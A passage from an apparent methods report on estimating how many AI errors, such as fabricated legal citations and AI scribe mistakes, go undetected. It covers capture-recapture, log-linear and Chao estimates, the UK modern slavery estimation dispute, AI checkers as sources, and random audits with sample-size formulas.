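The opposing lawyers and the judge are the most obvious pair of sources in a court, but they are not independent. According to Best Lawyers, the lawyers Lorne and Fraser MacLean discovered in a British Columbia family case that their opponent, Chong Ke, had filed fake cases, and Ke then told the court that the filing was not an attempt to mislead it. A single discovery like this puts the error on both the opponents' list and the judge's.

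Judges find some fakes unaided. In *Hussein v Canada* (2025), described by Reingold and Burns, the Federal Court could not locate several authorities and repeatedly ordered the applicant's side to supply them. The applicant's lawyer then revealed the use of Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration lawyers, which had invented two cases and misused a real one. We can learn how well judges find fakes by themselves only from discoveries like this one.

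An invented example shows how much tip-offs can lower the estimate. Suppose lawyers file 600 AI errors. Opponents notice 120 of them and tell the judge about 60. Judges also notice one in ten of the errors nobody tells them about, which adds 6 from the opponents' list and 48 that the opponents missed. The judges' list then has 114 errors, and 66 of them are also on the opponents' list. The estimate is 120 × 114 / 66, or about 207, while the actual number is 600.

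Analysts could read the decisions and set aside any error that the judge learned of from someone else. That would only partly solve the problem, because nobody knows whether the judge would have found those errors anyway.

Statisticians measure dependence with an odds ratio. In the hospital example, this is the odds that the coders find an error the pharmacists found, divided by the odds that the coders find an error the pharmacists missed. An odds ratio of 1 means independence. If it is above 1, the two groups tend to find the same errors, and if it is below 1, different ones. The number of errors both groups missed is 180 multiplied by the odds ratio.

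| Odds ratio (invented) | Missed by both | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 60 | 240 |
| 1 | 180 | 360 |
| 3 | 540 | 720 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 1,980 |

Every row is equally consistent with the hospital's lists of 120 and 90, with 30 in common. Ge and colleagues point out that such data cannot confirm independence, which is often doubtful in practice. An odds ratio of 10 is plausible, since the odds ratio in the example of judges and opponents is 11.

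An odds ratio below 1 could arise if the hospital's staff specialised. Pharmacists would concentrate on medication and coders on diagnoses, so the two groups would find few of the same errors even if both were excellent at their own task, and the estimate of missed errors would be too high.

The analyst usually knows enough about the two sources to tell the direction of the bias, even without knowing its size. If opponents regularly alert judges and nothing biases the estimate in the other direction, the estimate is a minimum. A minimum of 360 is still useful because it shows that the 180 known errors are at most half of the total. Analysts can learn more by adding a third source, or by choosing at random which work one of the sources checks, which makes that source independent of the other by design.

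### Errors that are hard or impossible to find

Two checkers who never communicate can still find the same errors because some errors are easy to spot. Suppose a set of briefs contains 200 citations of non-existent cases and 400 misrepresentations of real ones. Each of two checkers finds half of the non-existent cases but only a tenth of the misrepresentations. Each list has 140 errors, and 54 of them are on both lists. The estimated total is 140 × 140 / 54, or about 363 errors, while the true total is 600.

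The bias would vanish if even one of the checkers were equally good at finding both kinds of error. If the second checker found a fifth of each, its list would have 120 errors and the overlap would be 28, giving an estimate of 140 × 120 / 28 = 600. Estimating each type separately also works here, since 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 and 40 × 40 / 4 = 400. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of only four errors. An overlap of six would lower it to about 267, and an overlap of two would raise it to 800. Some misrepresentations are also subtler than others, so the same bias remains on a smaller scale within each type.

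*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how Lawrence and Giles estimated the number of indexable web pages in 1998 from the overlap between six search engines. They called the result a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. In 2004, Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data with a model in which some pages were easier to find than others, and their estimate was about two and a half times as large.

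AI errors seem to vary at least as much in how easy they are to catch. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a language model's answers to scholarly questions. When nobody told them what to look for, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination. They rarely caught invented citation details, and then only by chance, as when one expert noticed a mistake in their own name. Once they had a list of error types to check, hallucinations were among the errors they identified most often. Two checkers without such a list could easily agree on a few glaring errors and miss the rest, which would make the estimate of missed errors too low. Ten experts are too few for the exact proportions to mean much, but giving both checkers a list of error types looks like an easy improvement.

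There are other errors that neither source can find, such as an AI scribe's omissions when there is no recording. If the hospital example included 100 such omissions, the true total would be 460, but the estimate would still be 360 because the lists would still have 120 and 90 errors, with 30 in common. The estimate covers only errors that at least one of the two groups had some chance of finding.

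### What two lists of court decisions would measure

Canada has two lists of court decisions that could be compared in this way. One is the set of Canadian entries in Charlotin's database. The other comes from a study described in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026). By 10 March 2026, that list covered 111 decisions since January 2024, in which Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. It had grown to 138 decisions by 13 April, according to *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (National Magazine, 2026), and to 186 by early July, according to *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026).

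Courtready, which Macintosh Zheng co-founded and which offers a citation-checking tool, searched decisions on CanLII, a public database of Canadian law, for phrases that judges use when they cannot verify an authority or when they discuss AI (Courtready, 2026). Charlotin also records decisions, so neither list can include an error that no judge mentioned in writing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one list had 100 decisions, the other had 120, and 80 were on both. The estimated total would be 150 decisions, and the two lists together would contain 140 of them. The missing ten would be decisions that mention fake cases but that both researchers overlooked. The estimate would not cover fakes that the judge missed. Even a perfect overlap would show only that both researchers search thoroughly, and judges might still be missing one fake in ten or nine in ten.

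Macintosh Zheng acknowledges that such research cannot detect fakes that the court and all the parties missed. Estimating how many there are would require at least one source compiled by checking the filings themselves.

Comparing the Canadian lists would raise other problems, even if the aim were only to estimate the number of decisions. Both lists are public, so either researcher could learn of a case from the other, and both are more likely to find a decision that discusses AI at length. Their criteria also differ. Courtready counts non-existent cases, including those in 29 decisions where the court did not establish where the fakes came from, while Charlotin also accepts misrepresentations of real cases. The entry for *NCR v KKB*, an Alberta decision of July 2025, lists one misrepresented case, but the summary mentions "fabricated citations", so someone would have to read the decision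 to know whether it belongs in the comparison. The result could not be converted into a number of fake citations, because 54 of Courtready's 111 decisions do not identify the fakes they mention.

Databases built from news reports have a similar limit. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both draw mainly on news and trade media. Their overlap could at best estimate how many AI failures reached the press. Even that estimate would depend on what a small group of people read, since 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

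The entries that AIAAIC passed to the AI Incident Database would also inflate the overlap. An aviation project had to abandon capture-recapture for a similar reason. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a plan to estimate how many air accidents were missing from a new dataset and two worldwide compilations. The researchers had already fed both compilations into the dataset, so the overlap would have shown only that their software had read the files. The researchers add that no statistical model of dependence can fix this, because a list cannot be a separate source from a dataset that contains it.

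### How accurate the method was in proofreading and software inspection

People have used the method on written errors for decades, and in software they have been able to compare its estimates with the actual number of errors. The mathematician George Pólya described the proofreading version in 1976. As Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* explains, two proofreaders read the same manuscript separately and find A and B misprints, with C in common. Both missed about (A − C)(B − C) / C misprints. Readers soon pointed out that Deming and Chandra Sekhar had published the same estimate in 1949, and that demographers were using it to count births and deaths missing from official registers. One reader, Ralph Winter, suggested dividing by C + 1 so that the formula would still work when the proofreaders found no misprints in common. This is another form of Chapman's correction. For the hospital example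 it gives 90 × 60 / 31, or 174 missed errors, which matches Chapman's total of 354 minus the 180 errors found.

Pólya's argument was informal, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) supplies a rigorous theorem for it. The main weakness is that some misprints may be harder to spot than others. In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) criticised a related model in which a reader has the same chance of catching every misprint, and warned that its conclusions can be extremely misleading when those chances differ.

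In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues brought capture-recapture to software inspection, in which several engineers read a design document separately and list its defects. They had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said they did, but this is weak evidence because people who have missed a defect have no reason to suspect it is there.

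*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested such estimates against known numbers of defects. It used eight versions of requirements documents, each containing 15 to 29 defects and read by six to eight software professionals at a NASA centre. The researchers grouped these inspectors into every possible team of two, then of three, and so on, and compared each team's estimate with the true number. The conditions were better than any court or hospital is likely to offer, because the inspectors worked alone, nobody corrected defects between readings, and two people checked the lists so that the same defect counted only once.

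With two inspectors, the standard estimate that corresponds to Lincoln-Petersen was typically 45% too low, or 11 for a document with 20 defects. It was unavailable for 27 of the 139 possible pairs, presumably because those inspectors found no defects in common. With three inspectors, it was still 34% too low. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife, an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its better performance suggests that differences in difficulty caused much of the shortfall.

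Correcting estimates that are usually too low by scaling them all up, such as dividing by 0.55 when they are usually 45% too low, can make them much more variable. Briand and colleagues tried this, calculating the correction for each document from the other documents. With two inspectors, it roughly tripled the variance. Estimates that had been much too low stayed too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high. A correction factor from one hospital would probably work no better in another, where the notes, the staff and the AI system all differ.

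Other studies mostly agree about the direction of the bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining errors, because inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. Their inspectors read a text with spelling and grammatical errors, so the experiment is closer than most to checking briefs. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used requirements documents from a student project, with defects that arose naturally. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, so the method does not always underestimate.

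Some results are more favourable. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) found that an estimator that allows two inspectors to differ in ability helps people decide whether to inspect a document again. But this was a simulation, in which the estimator worked well when its assumptions were met, and deciding whether to inspect again requires much less precision than estimating how many defects remain. *Estimating the number of components with defects* (Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues) reports that capture-recapture and two other kinds of method worked quite well in a case study of software after release. That study counted defective components rather than individual defects, which may be easier.

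In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found that most studies had evaluated the models and that a majority recommended the jackknife, but that the field still lacked experience of using them in practice. Inspectors' own guesses may be a good alternative to these models. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which people's estimates of how much they had found had a median error of zero.

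### Attempts with AI errors

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of undetected AI errors in legal or medical work. The closest attempt is in *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on how people can structure their work with AI systems. It applies the formulas after the fact to defects in AI-assisted work, such as false citations and arithmetic mistakes. A "builder" found none and an "auditor" found 12. Because they found no defects in common, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is undefined, and Chapman's version gives 1 × 13 / 1 − 1 = 12.

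That estimate equals the number of errors the auditor found because the builder found none. When one source finds no errors, Chapman's formula always returns the other source's count, however many errors the auditor missed, so the estimate is not evidence that the auditor missed nothing. The paper's figure of about 100% for the auditor's chance of finding a defect has the same flaw, because the builder found no defects that could be used to test the auditor.

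## Using three or more sources and testing the assumptions

With only two sources, analysts have to guess how strongly the sources depend on each other. A third source lets them estimate part of that dependence. Among the errors the third source found, they can count how many the first two both found, how many only one of them found, and how many both missed.

### Seven counts and one empty cell

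Suppose the hospital from the earlier example repeats its review in another month and adds a third source, patients who read their own notes online. The numbers are invented.

| Pharmacists | Coders | Patients | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| found | found | found | 10 |
| found | found | missed | 20 |
| found | missed | found | 15 |
| missed | found | found | 12 |
| found | missed | missed | 80 |
| missed | found | missed | 60 |
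| missed | missed | found | 50 |
| missed | missed | missed | unknown |

Together the three groups found 247 different errors. The pharmacists found 125 of them, the coders 102 and the patients 87.

Of the 87 errors that patients found, 10 were also found by both the pharmacists and the coders, 15 by the pharmacists only, 12 by the coders only, and 50 by neither group. All four counts are known, so the odds ratio can be calculated directly as (10 × 50) / (15 × 12), or about 2.8. The pharmacists and coders therefore tended to find the same errors, among those that patients noticed.

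If we assume that the odds ratio is also 2.8 among errors that patients missed, we can estimate x, the number of errors that everyone missed, from 20 × x / (80 × 60) = 2.8. Using the unrounded odds ratio, x ≈ 667, so the estimated total is 247 + 667 = 914.

### Log-linear models and the assumption that no data can test

Statisticians usually get this result from a log-linear model. The model starts from a baseline, the expected number of errors that nobody found. It multiplies the baseline by one factor for each source that found an error, and by a further factor for each pair of sources that found it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, hence the name:

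log(expected count) = baseline + source terms + pair terms + three-way term

In the hospital example, the baseline is 667, the pharmacists' factor is 0.12, the coders' is 0.09 and the factor for the pair is 2.8. Multiplying all four gives 20, the number of errors that pharmacists and coders both found but patients missed.

The complete model for three sources has eight terms, but the hospital has only seven counts, so the analyst must fix at least one term. The usual choice is to set the three-way term to zero. This assumes that pharmacists and coders are just as inclined to find the same errors whether or not patients noticed them. The assumption could easily be false, because patients probably notice a wrong operation more readily than a wrong drug code, and the two professions may overlap more on one kind of error than on the other. Testing it would require the count in the empty cell,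 which is the number the analyst is trying to estimate.

Analysts can also leave out some or all of the pair terms. Without any of them, the model treats the three sources as independent and estimates only 201 missed errors. It predicts that 5.5 errors would be found by all three sources. The actual number was 10, but a standard test does not reject the model (p = 0.20). The difference between 201 and 667 missed errors therefore depends largely on four or five errors that all three sources found.

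Automatic model selection can give different estimates depending on where the search starts. A common criterion, Akaike's, favours a close fit and penalises extra terms. If the analyst starts with the independence model, adding any one pair term fails to improve the criterion, so the search stops there, with an estimate of 201. If the analyst starts with all three pair terms, removing any one makes the criterion worse, so the search stops with an estimate of 667. Even if the larger model is correct, chance alone gives its estimate a 95% interval of about 210 to 2,100.

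### Chao's estimate and when it is a lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a simpler formula, which uses only the number of errors that exactly one source found and the number that exactly two found. For three sources, the estimated number of missed errors is

singles² / (3 × doubles) = 190² / (3 × 47) ≈ 256

This makes the total 503. If every source has the same chance p of finding every error, the expected share of errors that all three miss is (1 − p)³, the share that exactly one finds is 3p(1 − p)², and the share that exactly two find is 3p²(1 − p). Squaring the share found by exactly one source and dividing by three times the share found by exactly two gives (1 − p)³, so the formula is exact when the counts match their expected values.

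If some errors are harder to find than others, the hard ones make up most of the errors that every source misses but few of those found by exactly one or two sources. Chao's formula then gives too low a number, which follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so statisticians usually read its estimate as a lower bound.

Both 256 and 667 are compatible with the hospital's counts. The model with all pair terms has seven free terms for seven counts, so it reproduces them exactly whether or not its assumption is true. Chao's formula doesn't predict which source finds which errors, so the counts can't contradict it either.

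Chao's formula no longer gives a lower bound if the sources differ greatly in thoroughness. Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 equally difficult errors, and three independent sources find 50%, 10% and 10% of them. On average, 405 errors appear on none of their lists, 495 on exactly one and 95 on exactly two. Chao's formula gives 495² / (3 × 95), or about 860 missed errors, more than twice the true number. In the hospital example, the three lists are similar in length, so this effect would raise the estimate by only about 2%.

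Sources that tend to find different errors also make the estimate too high, for example when doctors correct the pharmacists' findings before the coders look. False entries and missed matches raise it too, because both add singles. If 20 of the hospital's 190 singles were not AI errors, the estimate of missed errors would fall from 256 to 205, and the known total would fall by 20.

### What happens when errors differ in difficulty

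In the earlier citation example, each checker found half of the 200 non-existent cases and a tenth of the 400 misrepresentations, and the estimate from two checkers was 363 errors when the true total was 600. A third checker with the same abilities would raise the estimate to 399 with Chao's formula and to 489 with the log-linear model that includes all pair terms. Even the higher estimate leaves out a third of the errors that all three checkers missed.

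*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) derives a formula for this kind of bias. As the population grows, the estimated number of missed cases approaches the true number multiplied by e^γ, where γ is the term the analyst wrongly set to zero. In the citation example, the model estimates 205 missed errors and the true number is 317, so e^γ is about 0.65.

They also show that differences in difficulty, which tend to make two-source estimates too low, can bias estimates from three or more sources in either direction. In one of their calculations, where the sources miss about three quarters of the population and the chance of finding a case varies moderately, the estimate is about half the true number. Adding a third source reduces the bias considerably, but adding three more hardly changes it. A hospital that already has three sources would probably learn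 more from a different kind of check than from a fourth list of the same kind.

A latent-class model tries to account for differences in difficulty by dividing the errors into hidden groups, such as easy and hard ones, and assuming that the sources are independent within each group. This describes the citation example exactly, but three checkers are too few to fit the model. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, prove that the counts determine the number of missed cases only if there are at least twice as many sources as groups, so two groups require at least four sources.

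Bayesian versions can produce an answer with fewer sources because they add a prior, a statement of which values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the counts. They can also average over many models instead of choosing one. But if the counts don't determine the answer, the prior keeps influencing the result, however many errors the sources find. Binette and Steorts encountered this problem in practice when they fitted a latent-class model to records of 8,234 presumed trafficking victims in the Netherlands. Their simulations settled around two different answers and rarely moved between them.

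### The identifying assumption

Every method so far needs a rule for estimating the empty cell from the observed counts. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues call this rule the identifying assumption and argue that researchers often adopt one without stating or defending it. Two models can fit the observed counts equally well and give arbitrarily different totals.

One example is the number of civilians killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999. Four lists contained 4,400 deaths in total. Three came from interviews by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, and the fourth from exhumations. If the four-way term is zero, the estimate is 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. If the bar association's list and the Human Rights Watch list are independent of each other, the estimate is 9,691, with an interval of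 8,074 to 11,308.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the second assumption because people can judge it from what they know about the interviews. The two organisations worked in similar places, and neither tried to include or exclude witnesses who had spoken to the other. Hardly anyone has an intuition about a four-way term, which concerns ratios of odds ratios. But Human Rights Watch chose some areas because of reports of abuses, which might have made the two lists overlap more than independent lists would. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation assuming moderate positive dependence, which raised the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942.

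Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues also recommend keeping every term that the counts can determine, since wrongly removing one adds another source of bias. *Discussion on "The central role of the identifying assumption"* (2024) raises the concern that such large models may fit the noise in the counts and predict poorly. This concern seems justified for small datasets, since the larger model's estimate in the hospital example depends heavily on ten errors. Both approaches still rely on the untestable assumption, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise publishing no estimate if no assumption can be defended.

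### The dispute over modern slavery in the United Kingdom

The best-known argument about these methods concerns modern slavery, a term that covers forced labour, human trafficking and similar exploitation. In 2014 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published an estimate by the statistician Bernard Silverman that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013. The estimate became part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Lists from police forces, local authorities, charities and other bodies contained 2,744 people, so most of the estimated victims were on no list. According to the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), 91% of the known victims were on only one list.

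In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) examined a five-list version that Silverman had published with Bales and Hesketh. Its estimate was 11,313, with a 95% interval of 9,889 to 13,063. The model had no three-way terms. Silverman, Bales and Hesketh had used significance tests to select six of the ten possible pair terms, then calculated the interval as though they had known from the start which terms to include.

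Whitehead and colleagues tested the selection procedure on 10,000 datasets simulated from a model with all ten pair terms and 8,432 unrecorded victims. The procedure gave an average estimate of 12,193, and its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. When they kept all ten pair terms, the intervals contained it 94.4% of the time. But on the real data that model gave an interval of 6,155 to 20,761, which is far less useful to a government.

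Their other objection concerned the three-way terms. They started from a model that included these and removed terms one at a time, as in the second search on the hospital data. This gave an estimate of 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that does not overlap Silverman's. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for this purpose and suggested following changes in the number of recorded victims instead. That has the problem described at the start, that recorded cases can rise because people look harder. Whitehead and colleagues acknowledged this but considered the limitation easier for users to see.

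Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, had meanwhile re-examined the estimate and found that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers, and that some ways of choosing a model may select one of them. A new Bayesian method gave stable results on three slavery datasets and the Kosovo data. Whitehead and colleagues were not persuaded, because the Bayesian analysis also assumes with certainty that there are no three-way terms, so no data could change that assumption. The stable results are reassuring about the choice of pair terms, but they are not evidence that three-way terms are absent, because all the analyses assume this.

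*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method, and *Whitehead et al. Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) answered it. According to the response, Vincent and colleagues objected that such criticism would disqualify the entire field of statistical modelling. They also thought the simulation should have left out the four pair terms that the original analysis had found non-significant. Whitehead and colleagues replied that a sound procedure should work whether or not those terms are present.

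Whitehead and colleagues were right that the original interval was too narrow. Chan, Silverman and Vincent developed a bootstrap that repeats the selection of terms on many resampled datasets, so its intervals include the uncertainty that selection creates. For the British data, it gave an interval of 9,300 to 14,300. In one simulated example, its 95% intervals contained the true number 90% of the time, compared with 61.4% for intervals that ignored the selection. The choice of terms had less effect on Silverman's central estimate, which changes only from 11,313 to 11,233 when all ten pair terms are kept.

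The argument over three-way terms can't be resolved that way. The model that gives 5,552 is better by Akaike's criterion, but Silverman's is better by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra terms more heavily. Nobody can determine from the counts which penalty is appropriate.

Binette and Steorts tested the method against known totals by taking one list, treating its length as unknown, and estimating it from the other lists. For example, British local authorities had recorded 94 victims, 40 of whom were also on at least one other list, so the test was to estimate the 94 from the overlaps among those 40. Over ten such tests on data from three countries, estimates from a method like Silverman's were typically about 15% too low, and 90% of its intervals contained the true number. The latent-class method's estimates were about 40% too low, and 60% of its intervals contained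 the true number. A model that assumed independence gave estimates about 25% too low, and 88% of its intervals contained the true number.

Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging. They also point out that everyone in such a test is on at least one list, so the test leaves out the people who are hardest to find. On the full British data, they found that a few more or fewer recorded victims could widen Silverman's type of interval to between 4 and 12 times the number observed, or roughly 11,000 to 33,000 people.

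Officials have not settled the dispute either. In March 2020 the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method, citing changes in the data sources, dependence on administrative data and problems with the statistical model. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's 2025 review recommends it again as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the overall total. In that passage, the review attributes the statistics office's position to difficulty obtaining suitable lists and does not address its concern about the model. The review's authors work at the Rights Lab in Nottingham, where Silverman was based in 2019, so they are not neutral, although they do list the method's assumptions and several ways those assumptions can fail.

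The review also reports that since 2019 the Home Office has merged several referrals of the same person into one record without keeping the name of every referring organisation, so nobody can reconstruct the overlap between their lists. A register of AI errors could easily create the same problem, so it should keep one record per error and list everyone who reported it.

### AI checkers as sources

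Hospitals and law firms can use AI systems to check documents as well as to draft them, which makes it easy to add sources. But AI checkers may not be independent. Two models trained on much of the same text may miss the same false statement, and running one model twice hardly provides a second source.

In *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) measured shared mistakes in medical speech recognition, the step in which an AI scribe turns sound into text. They ran eight systems on 50 recordings of medical talks, more than eight hours in total, and compared the results with transcripts that a person had corrected. All eight systems agreed on the wrong text in 78 of the 4,914 errors (1.6%).

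That is a small share, but eight independent systems would rarely if ever all make the same mistake. Each system differed from the consensus of the other seven in 7% to 28% of places. Multiplying the eight rates gives far less than one place in the whole collection where all eight would be wrong, even counting places where they chose different wrong words.

The true share may be somewhat higher than 1.6%, because the person who corrected the transcripts sometimes consulted the consensus and could have accepted a shared mistake. Two or three similar systems would probably share more errors than a varied panel of eight, in which a single correct system is enough to break the agreement. The two oldest systems tended to do badly on the same recordings, which Karbalaie and colleagues think may reflect their similar designs. This is only indirect evidence, because they may have gotten different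 words wrong. The 1.6% figure also may not apply to checking citations, which is a different task from transcribing speech.

An invented example shows how a shared blind spot affects the estimate. A set of briefs contains 1,000 AI errors, including 300 that none of three AI checkers can detect. Each checker independently finds 60% of the other 700. On average, all three find 151 errors, each pair finds another 101 that the third misses, and each checker finds 67 alone, for a total of 655.

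The independence model, the model with all pair terms, Chao's formula and any two of the checkers all give an estimated total of 700. The checkers appear to have missed 45 errors but actually missed 345. In general, if a share s of errors lies in a blind spot common to every source, and the method works for the rest, the estimated total is (1 − s) × N, where N is the true total. A blind spot of 1.6% would lower 1,000 to 984, which hardly matters, while one of 30% lowers it to 700. Comparing the methods can't reveal a blind spot, because 700 errors without one would produce exactly the same counts.

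Combining checkers that work in different ways is probably the best protection. A program that looks up each citation in a legal database doesn't depend on a language model's training data. A lawyer who reads the cited case may notice a misrepresentation that both the program and the model would miss. All three may still miss some errors, and only checks against independent evidence, such as a recording of the consultation, could show how many.

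### From one estimate to a published range

Analysts can begin by dropping one source at a time. In the hospital example, this gives three two-source estimates of the total: 403, 425 and 435. If one had been very different, the analyst would look for a reason, such as poor matching or one group alerting another. But their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. In the citation example, every pair of checkers gives an estimate of 363, while the true total is 600.

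Binette and Steorts's test, which applies the two-source formula to a known total, is more informative here. The pharmacists found 125 errors. The coders also found 30 of these, the patients found 25, and both groups found 10. From these overlaps, the formula estimates that the pharmacists found 30 × 25 / 10 = 75 errors, which is 40% too low. The same test gives 66 instead of 102 for the coders and 55 instead of 87 for the patients. All three estimates are too low by a similar proportion, so the sources probably tend to find the same errors, and the true total is probably higher than the two-source estimates.

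The next step is to estimate each type of error separately, but small counts make these estimates even less reliable than with two sources. In the citation example, the expected number of misrepresentations that all three checkers find is 0.4, so the actual count will usually be zero or one. With the other counts at their expected values, the model with all pair terms estimates no missed misrepresentations if that count is zero and 729 if it is one, while the true number is 292. Chao's formula doesn't use that count and gives 292, so it is the safer choice for rare types as long as the sources are about equally thorough.

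The analyst then varies the assumption that the data can't test. In the hospital example, the log-linear model used an odds ratio of 2.8 between pharmacists and coders among the errors that patients missed, so the analyst tries other values. People who know how the two groups work should choose the range before they see the results. The table lists the invented estimates for the hospital.

| Method or assumption | Missed by all three | Total |
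|---|---|---|
| Coders and patients only | 156 | 403 |
| Pharmacists and coders only | 178 | 425 |
| Pharmacists and patients only | 188 | 435 |
| All three sources independent | 201 | 448 |
| Chao's formula | 256 | 503 |
| All pair terms, odds ratio 1.4 | 333 | 580 |
| All pair terms, odds ratio 2.8 | 667 | 914 |
| All pair terms, odds ratio 5.6 | 1,333 | 1,580 |

The hospital should publish the full range of estimates, from about 400 to 1,600 errors, along with the seven counts so that others can try different assumptions. It should also give the chance interval for each estimate and explain which assumptions it finds most plausible. Even the lowest estimate implies that the three groups missed more than a third of the errors, though this could be wrong if the lists contain many false entries or if doctors corrected errors between the reviews.

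Using a check of randomly chosen notes as one source could narrow the range considerably. Ge and colleagues show that analysts can then merge all the other sources into one list, regardless of how those sources depend on one another.

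## Checking a random sample of finished work

All the estimates so far rely on errors that somebody happened to find. A random audit instead checks a random sample of finished work. The share of faulty documents in the sample estimates the share in all the work, without guessing how judges, opponents or patients notice errors. Auditors can still miss errors or flag correct work, and much of the method corrects for these mistakes.

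### Drawing the sample and checking it

An audit needs a list of all the work it is meant to cover, such as every brief lawyers filed in one court in a year or every note a hospital's doctors signed in a month, because a document missing from the list can't enter the sample. The Volokh Conspiracy noted that opinions from American state trial courts rarely reach Westlaw, so a list taken from there would omit most of them. Canadian court decisions are easier to list because the CanLII database is free and, according to Liu and colleagues, generally complete from 2001 on.

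A computer picks documents at random, and the auditors have to check exactly those. Replacing a sealed or missing file with one that is easier to get would bias the sample, since the missing files may be worse than the rest, so it is better to report a range. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 briefs, if 50 are unavailable and 20 of the other 950 contain an error, the share with errors is between 2% (if none of the missing briefs has one) and 7% (if all of them do).

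Auditors can sample some groups more heavily than others if they weight the results afterwards. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people who represent themselves. An audit of professional work should therefore leave those people out or report them separately. Suppose a court receives 2,000 briefs from self-represented people and 8,000 from lawyers, and auditors check 500 of each. They find errors in 30 of the first group (6%) and 5 of the second (1%). The weighted prevalence for the whole court is (2,000 × 6% + 8,000 × 1%) / 10,000 = 2%. Pooling the two samples without weighting would give 3.5%.

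Checkers should not know who wrote the documents, whether AI was involved or whether anyone has already reported an error. A checker who knows that a judge has sanctioned a lawyer over a brief will search that brief harder than the others. Two people check each document separately against written rules, and a third settles their disagreements.

Reviewers can disagree often enough to change the estimate. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, asked three legal analysts with litigation experience whether cited pages supported the claims that lawyers and judges had made. Of the citations all three labelled, they agreed on nine of ten from court opinions and eight of ten from briefs. Liu and colleagues had a second expert review 40 of their misrepresentation labels, and the two agreed on 95%. Most of those misrepresentations were deliberate alterations, so mistakes in real briefs are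 probably harder to judge. If only 2% of documents are clearly faulty and a few percent more are doubtful, counting the doubtful ones as faulty can double the estimated error rate.

Liu and colleagues put ambiguous items in a separate category, for instance when a brief quoted "factchecking" as "fact checking". Auditors can do the same and calculate the prevalence with and without the doubtful cases. They should also report how often checkers agreed on the documents that at least one of them flagged. Overall agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare, because two people who each flagged 2% of documents at random would agree on 96%.

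### Sample sizes and the rule of three

The number of documents to check depends on the expected prevalence p and the margin of error d that the auditors will accept:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Reviewers need to check about 3,000 documents (3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005²) to measure a prevalence of 2% to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. Halving the margin quadruples the number of documents, so a margin of one point takes about 750 and a margin of a quarter of a point takes about 12,000.

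The total amount of work hardly affects the sample size unless the sample is a large part of it. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that 633,000 civil cases were pending in American federal courts in 2025. If each case contributed one document, an audit would still need to sample about 3,000 of them for the half-point margin. An audit of a single court with 10,000 documents would need about 2,300. Rare errors require much larger samples. To estimate a prevalence of 0.2% to within a quarter of its value, as in the first example, auditors have to check about 31,000 documents.

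The formula applies to documents chosen separately. Checking every citation in 100 briefs with 63 citations each produces 6,300 results, but these partly repeat one another because errors cluster, as in the *Prososki* brief. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of results by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of citations per brief and ρ is the correlation between citations in the same brief. With a correlation of 0.1, the 6,300 citations provide only about as much information as 875 independent ones.

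The usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is unreliable when auditors find few errors. If they find errors in 2 of 300 documents, the interval runs from an impossible −0.3% to 1.6%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0.2% to 2.4%.

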